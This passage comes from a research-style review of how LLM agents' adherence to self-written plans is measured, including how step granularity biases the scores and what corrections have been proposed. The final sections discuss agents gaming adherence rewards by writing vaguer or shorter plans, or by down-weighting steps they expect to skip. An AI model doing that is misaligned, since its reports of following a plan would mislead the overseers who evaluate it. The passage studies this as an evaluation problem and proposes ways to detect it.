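The hierarchical executor completed more steps and fixed more bugs than the predefined executor, but its adherence was little more than half as high because its plans were nearly three times as long. The adherence figures come from a single set of runs, and the success rates are averages over three.

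If the agent used all 24 permitted actions, each completed step took about 12, and finishing a plan of 13.65 steps would have taken about 160. The agent could not have scored well however closely it tried to follow the plan. On ALFWorld, with the same action limit and plans of almost the same length, the same executor completed 10.4 of 13.1 steps, because a household step is often a single command such as opening a drawer. The score of 0.163 therefore depends heavily on the size of the steps relative to the action limit.

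Only 0.5% of the hierarchical runs on SWE-bench completed the whole plan, so nearly all the successful runs must have fixed the bug without completing every planned step.

### More detail can help the agent succeed

Low scores for detailed plans would matter less if detail were useless. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, present AdaPlan-H, a method that trains a planner to write a broad plan first and then refine it into one or two more detailed versions if the task seems to need them. For comparison, they also trained planners that always wrote one, two or three levels. The ALFWorld figures below are success rates, and those for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, are average scores between 0 and 1:

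| Levels of detail | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 53% | 38% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 50% | 51% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive | 54% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that more levels tend to help, that too many can hurt, and that a planner should therefore adapt the level to the task. Their evidence that too many levels can hurt is weak. Going from two levels to three lowered only one of the four results, by three percentage points, and always using three levels beat the adaptive planner on both ScienceWorld tests.

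The study measures success, not adherence, but its results suggest that the two conflict. A developer who chose a planner by an all-or-nothing adherence score would probably favour one-level plans, which succeeded about half as often as three-level plans on ALFWorld. These results come from small, older models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger model may need less detail.

### Corrections that researchers have tried

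Process mining researchers ran into this problem with business software, which may record dozens of database events for what a manager would call one activity. In *Bridging abstraction layers in process mining*, Baier, Mendling and Weske (2014) group events until they are as broad as the activities in the process model. Their partly automatic method takes domain knowledge from existing process documentation, and it allows one event to belong to several activities and one activity to have several events. In *Matching events and activities by integrating behavioral aspects and label analysis*, Baier, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2017) call such a mapping essential for conformance checking. Another approach is to replace each broad activity in the model with a pattern of the small events that usually carry it out.

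This kind of grouping would stop a matcher from treating an agent's eleven retries as unannounced calls, but it wouldn't make two plans comparable. A company compares thousands of cases with one process model, so the level of detail is the same for all of them. An agent, however, writes a new plan for each task and chooses the size of the steps each time.

Liu and colleagues score every coding run under a given plan against the same list of phases, so an agent can't improve its score by wording a step more broadly. But the score still depends on how the researchers divide the work into phases. A run that skips reproduction but does everything else scores 0.83. If the researchers had merged reproduction and validation into one phase called "testing", the same run would score 1. Adding a phase can also raise the score. Devstral-small's phase fidelity rose to 1 once the plan listed the regression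 tests it was already running. Broad phases also omit details a user may care about, such as a refund check.

Reporting the length of plans is much simpler, and Oota and colleagues do it. On Mind2Web, 44.6% of DeepSeek's runs passed, compared with 28.2% of Gemma-4-26B's, but Gemma's plans were longer, averaging 5.7 steps to DeepSeek's 4.8. The two models are close on the shortest plans, at 73.3% and 70.1%. DeepSeek is well ahead on plans of 4 to 7 steps, and Gemma is slightly ahead on longer ones. So length explains only some of the overall gap. Qwen3.6-35B also averaged 4.8 steps but passed 36.1% of the time, so average length doesn't explain why it scored lower than DeepSeek.

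Aghzal and colleagues use a "decomposed" category, which keeps a human step from counting as missing when the model splits it into several. But they also report the share of the model's steps that match some human step, and in that figure a human step split into three counts as three matches. A model would raise the figure by splitting the steps it gets right.

### Corrections that remain proposals

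Coverage could weight steps by their consequences instead of counting them. The cost function in the alignments that Rehse and colleagues describe could include these weights, and AgentLTL already weights its rules for procedures supplied in the prompt. Applying weights to plans that agents write themselves is still a proposal.

If the refund check has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other four steps has a weight of 0.15, the agent that skipped only the refund check has a weighted coverage of 0.6. Splitting the check into four parts weighted 0.1 each leaves the score at 0.6. Merging is harder to correct. A combined "compare prices and refund policies" step has a weight of 0.55, so a matcher that can only mark a step "done" or "not done" gives a total of 1 or 0.45 instead of 0.6. Someone other than the agent should set the weights, since an agent could give a low weight to any step it expected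 to skip.

Evaluators could also score each run at several levels of detail and report the range. For the travel agent, a broad plan to choose a flight, book it and send the details gives coverage of 3/3 or 2/3, depending on whether partial completion counts. The original plan gives 4/5, and splitting every step as in the earlier table gives 8/12. The range of 67% to 100% is less misleading than 80% alone. If two agents' ranges don't overlap, the difference probably isn't due to how they divide their plans.

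Hierarchical plans already have two levels that evaluators could score. In one of Oota and colleagues' examples, the two subgoals are to get a pepper shaker and to put it in a drawer, and these break down into five smaller steps. If the drawer had already been open and the agent had sensibly skipped opening it, the agent would have completed four of the five steps but, by any reasonable standard, both subgoals.

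For other plans, a language model could write the broader and finer versions. Tan and colleagues have a prompt that asks for three versions of a plan with the same approach but different levels of detail. Their prompt also includes a record of the actions that completed the task, because they use it to produce training data. An evaluator would have to remove that record. Otherwise the model could write steps that fit what the agent did, and every agent would score high.

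A baseline from another task's plan would expose vague plans. The evaluator scores each trace against its own plan, then against a plan for a different task of the same type, and subtracts. With invented numbers:

| | Coverage, own plan | Coverage, another bug's plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad plan | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Detailed plan | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The broad plan fits nearly every bug-fixing run, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the agent followed it in this one. The baseline plan has to come from a similar task, because even a vague coding plan would look specific compared with a plan for booking a flight. The baseline also doesn't correct for how finely a plan is split into steps. Another task's plan would match very little whether the refund check is one step or four, so the agent would still score 80% with one step and 50% with four.

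Oota and colleagues used a similar baseline to test whether models choose suitable types of plan. They shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times and found that the actual choices did no better than the shuffled ones. They did not apply this baseline to matches between plans and actions.

### Could rewarding adherence produce vague plans?

If an agent writes its own plan and is rewarded for following it, the easiest way to increase the reward is to write a plan that is hard to violate. For an agent with a 90% chance of following each step, cutting the plan from seven steps to three raises the chance of a full match from 48% to 73%, even though the agent is still just as reliable on each step. Using broader wording and leaving out difficult steps both raise the per-step rate. Training could favour all three changes without the model intending any of them.

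There seems to be no published report of a model learning to write vaguer plans in this way. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the closest training studies were not designed to show it.

In the first stage of PilotRL, the model being trained doesn't write the plans, so training can't make them vaguer. In the next stage, Lu and colleagues have the model write plans and give each one up to five points each for correctness, executability and format. Executability measures how easily the agent can follow the plan, judged by how well the agent's actions match it, so a broad plan could score well. The points for correctness and a separate reward for completing the task favour plans that work, but a plan can be both correct and vague. The final stage drops the rewards for the plan and for adherence.

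For comparison, Lu and colleagues also applied the rewards from all three stages at once, which seems more likely to encourage vague plans. The average benchmark score was 3.3% lower than with separate stages, which they attribute to conflicting rewards. Their main results don't include how long or specific the plans were in either case, so they wouldn't show whether the plans became vaguer.

*Plan Before Search* (2026) guards against a different shortcut, in which a model copies its plan into its reasoning. It trains search agents to split a question into sub-questions, and rewards them when their reasoning at each step shares words with the corresponding sub-question. This reward reaches its maximum once the overlap passes a threshold, so copying more text doesn't increase it. The agent also gets this reward only when its final answer receives no reward, so in runs with a correct answer,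 adjusting the plan to get a better match has no benefit.

Another approach is to reward plans for being useful. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) trains a planner by rewarding it for how much its plans improve the results of two other agents, one strong and one weak. It uses both because a strong agent can succeed despite a bad plan, which would then get undeserved credit. "Investigate the code" would probably score low, because it gives a weak agent almost no guidance. But agents don't necessarily follow useful plans, so this reward can't replace a measure of adherence.

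Anyone who trains an agent on adherence could check for this problem with little extra work by tracking the number of steps per plan and how well the agent's actions score against a plan for a different task. If adherence rises during training while plans get shorter and fit other tasks better, the agent is probably learning to write less demanding plans.
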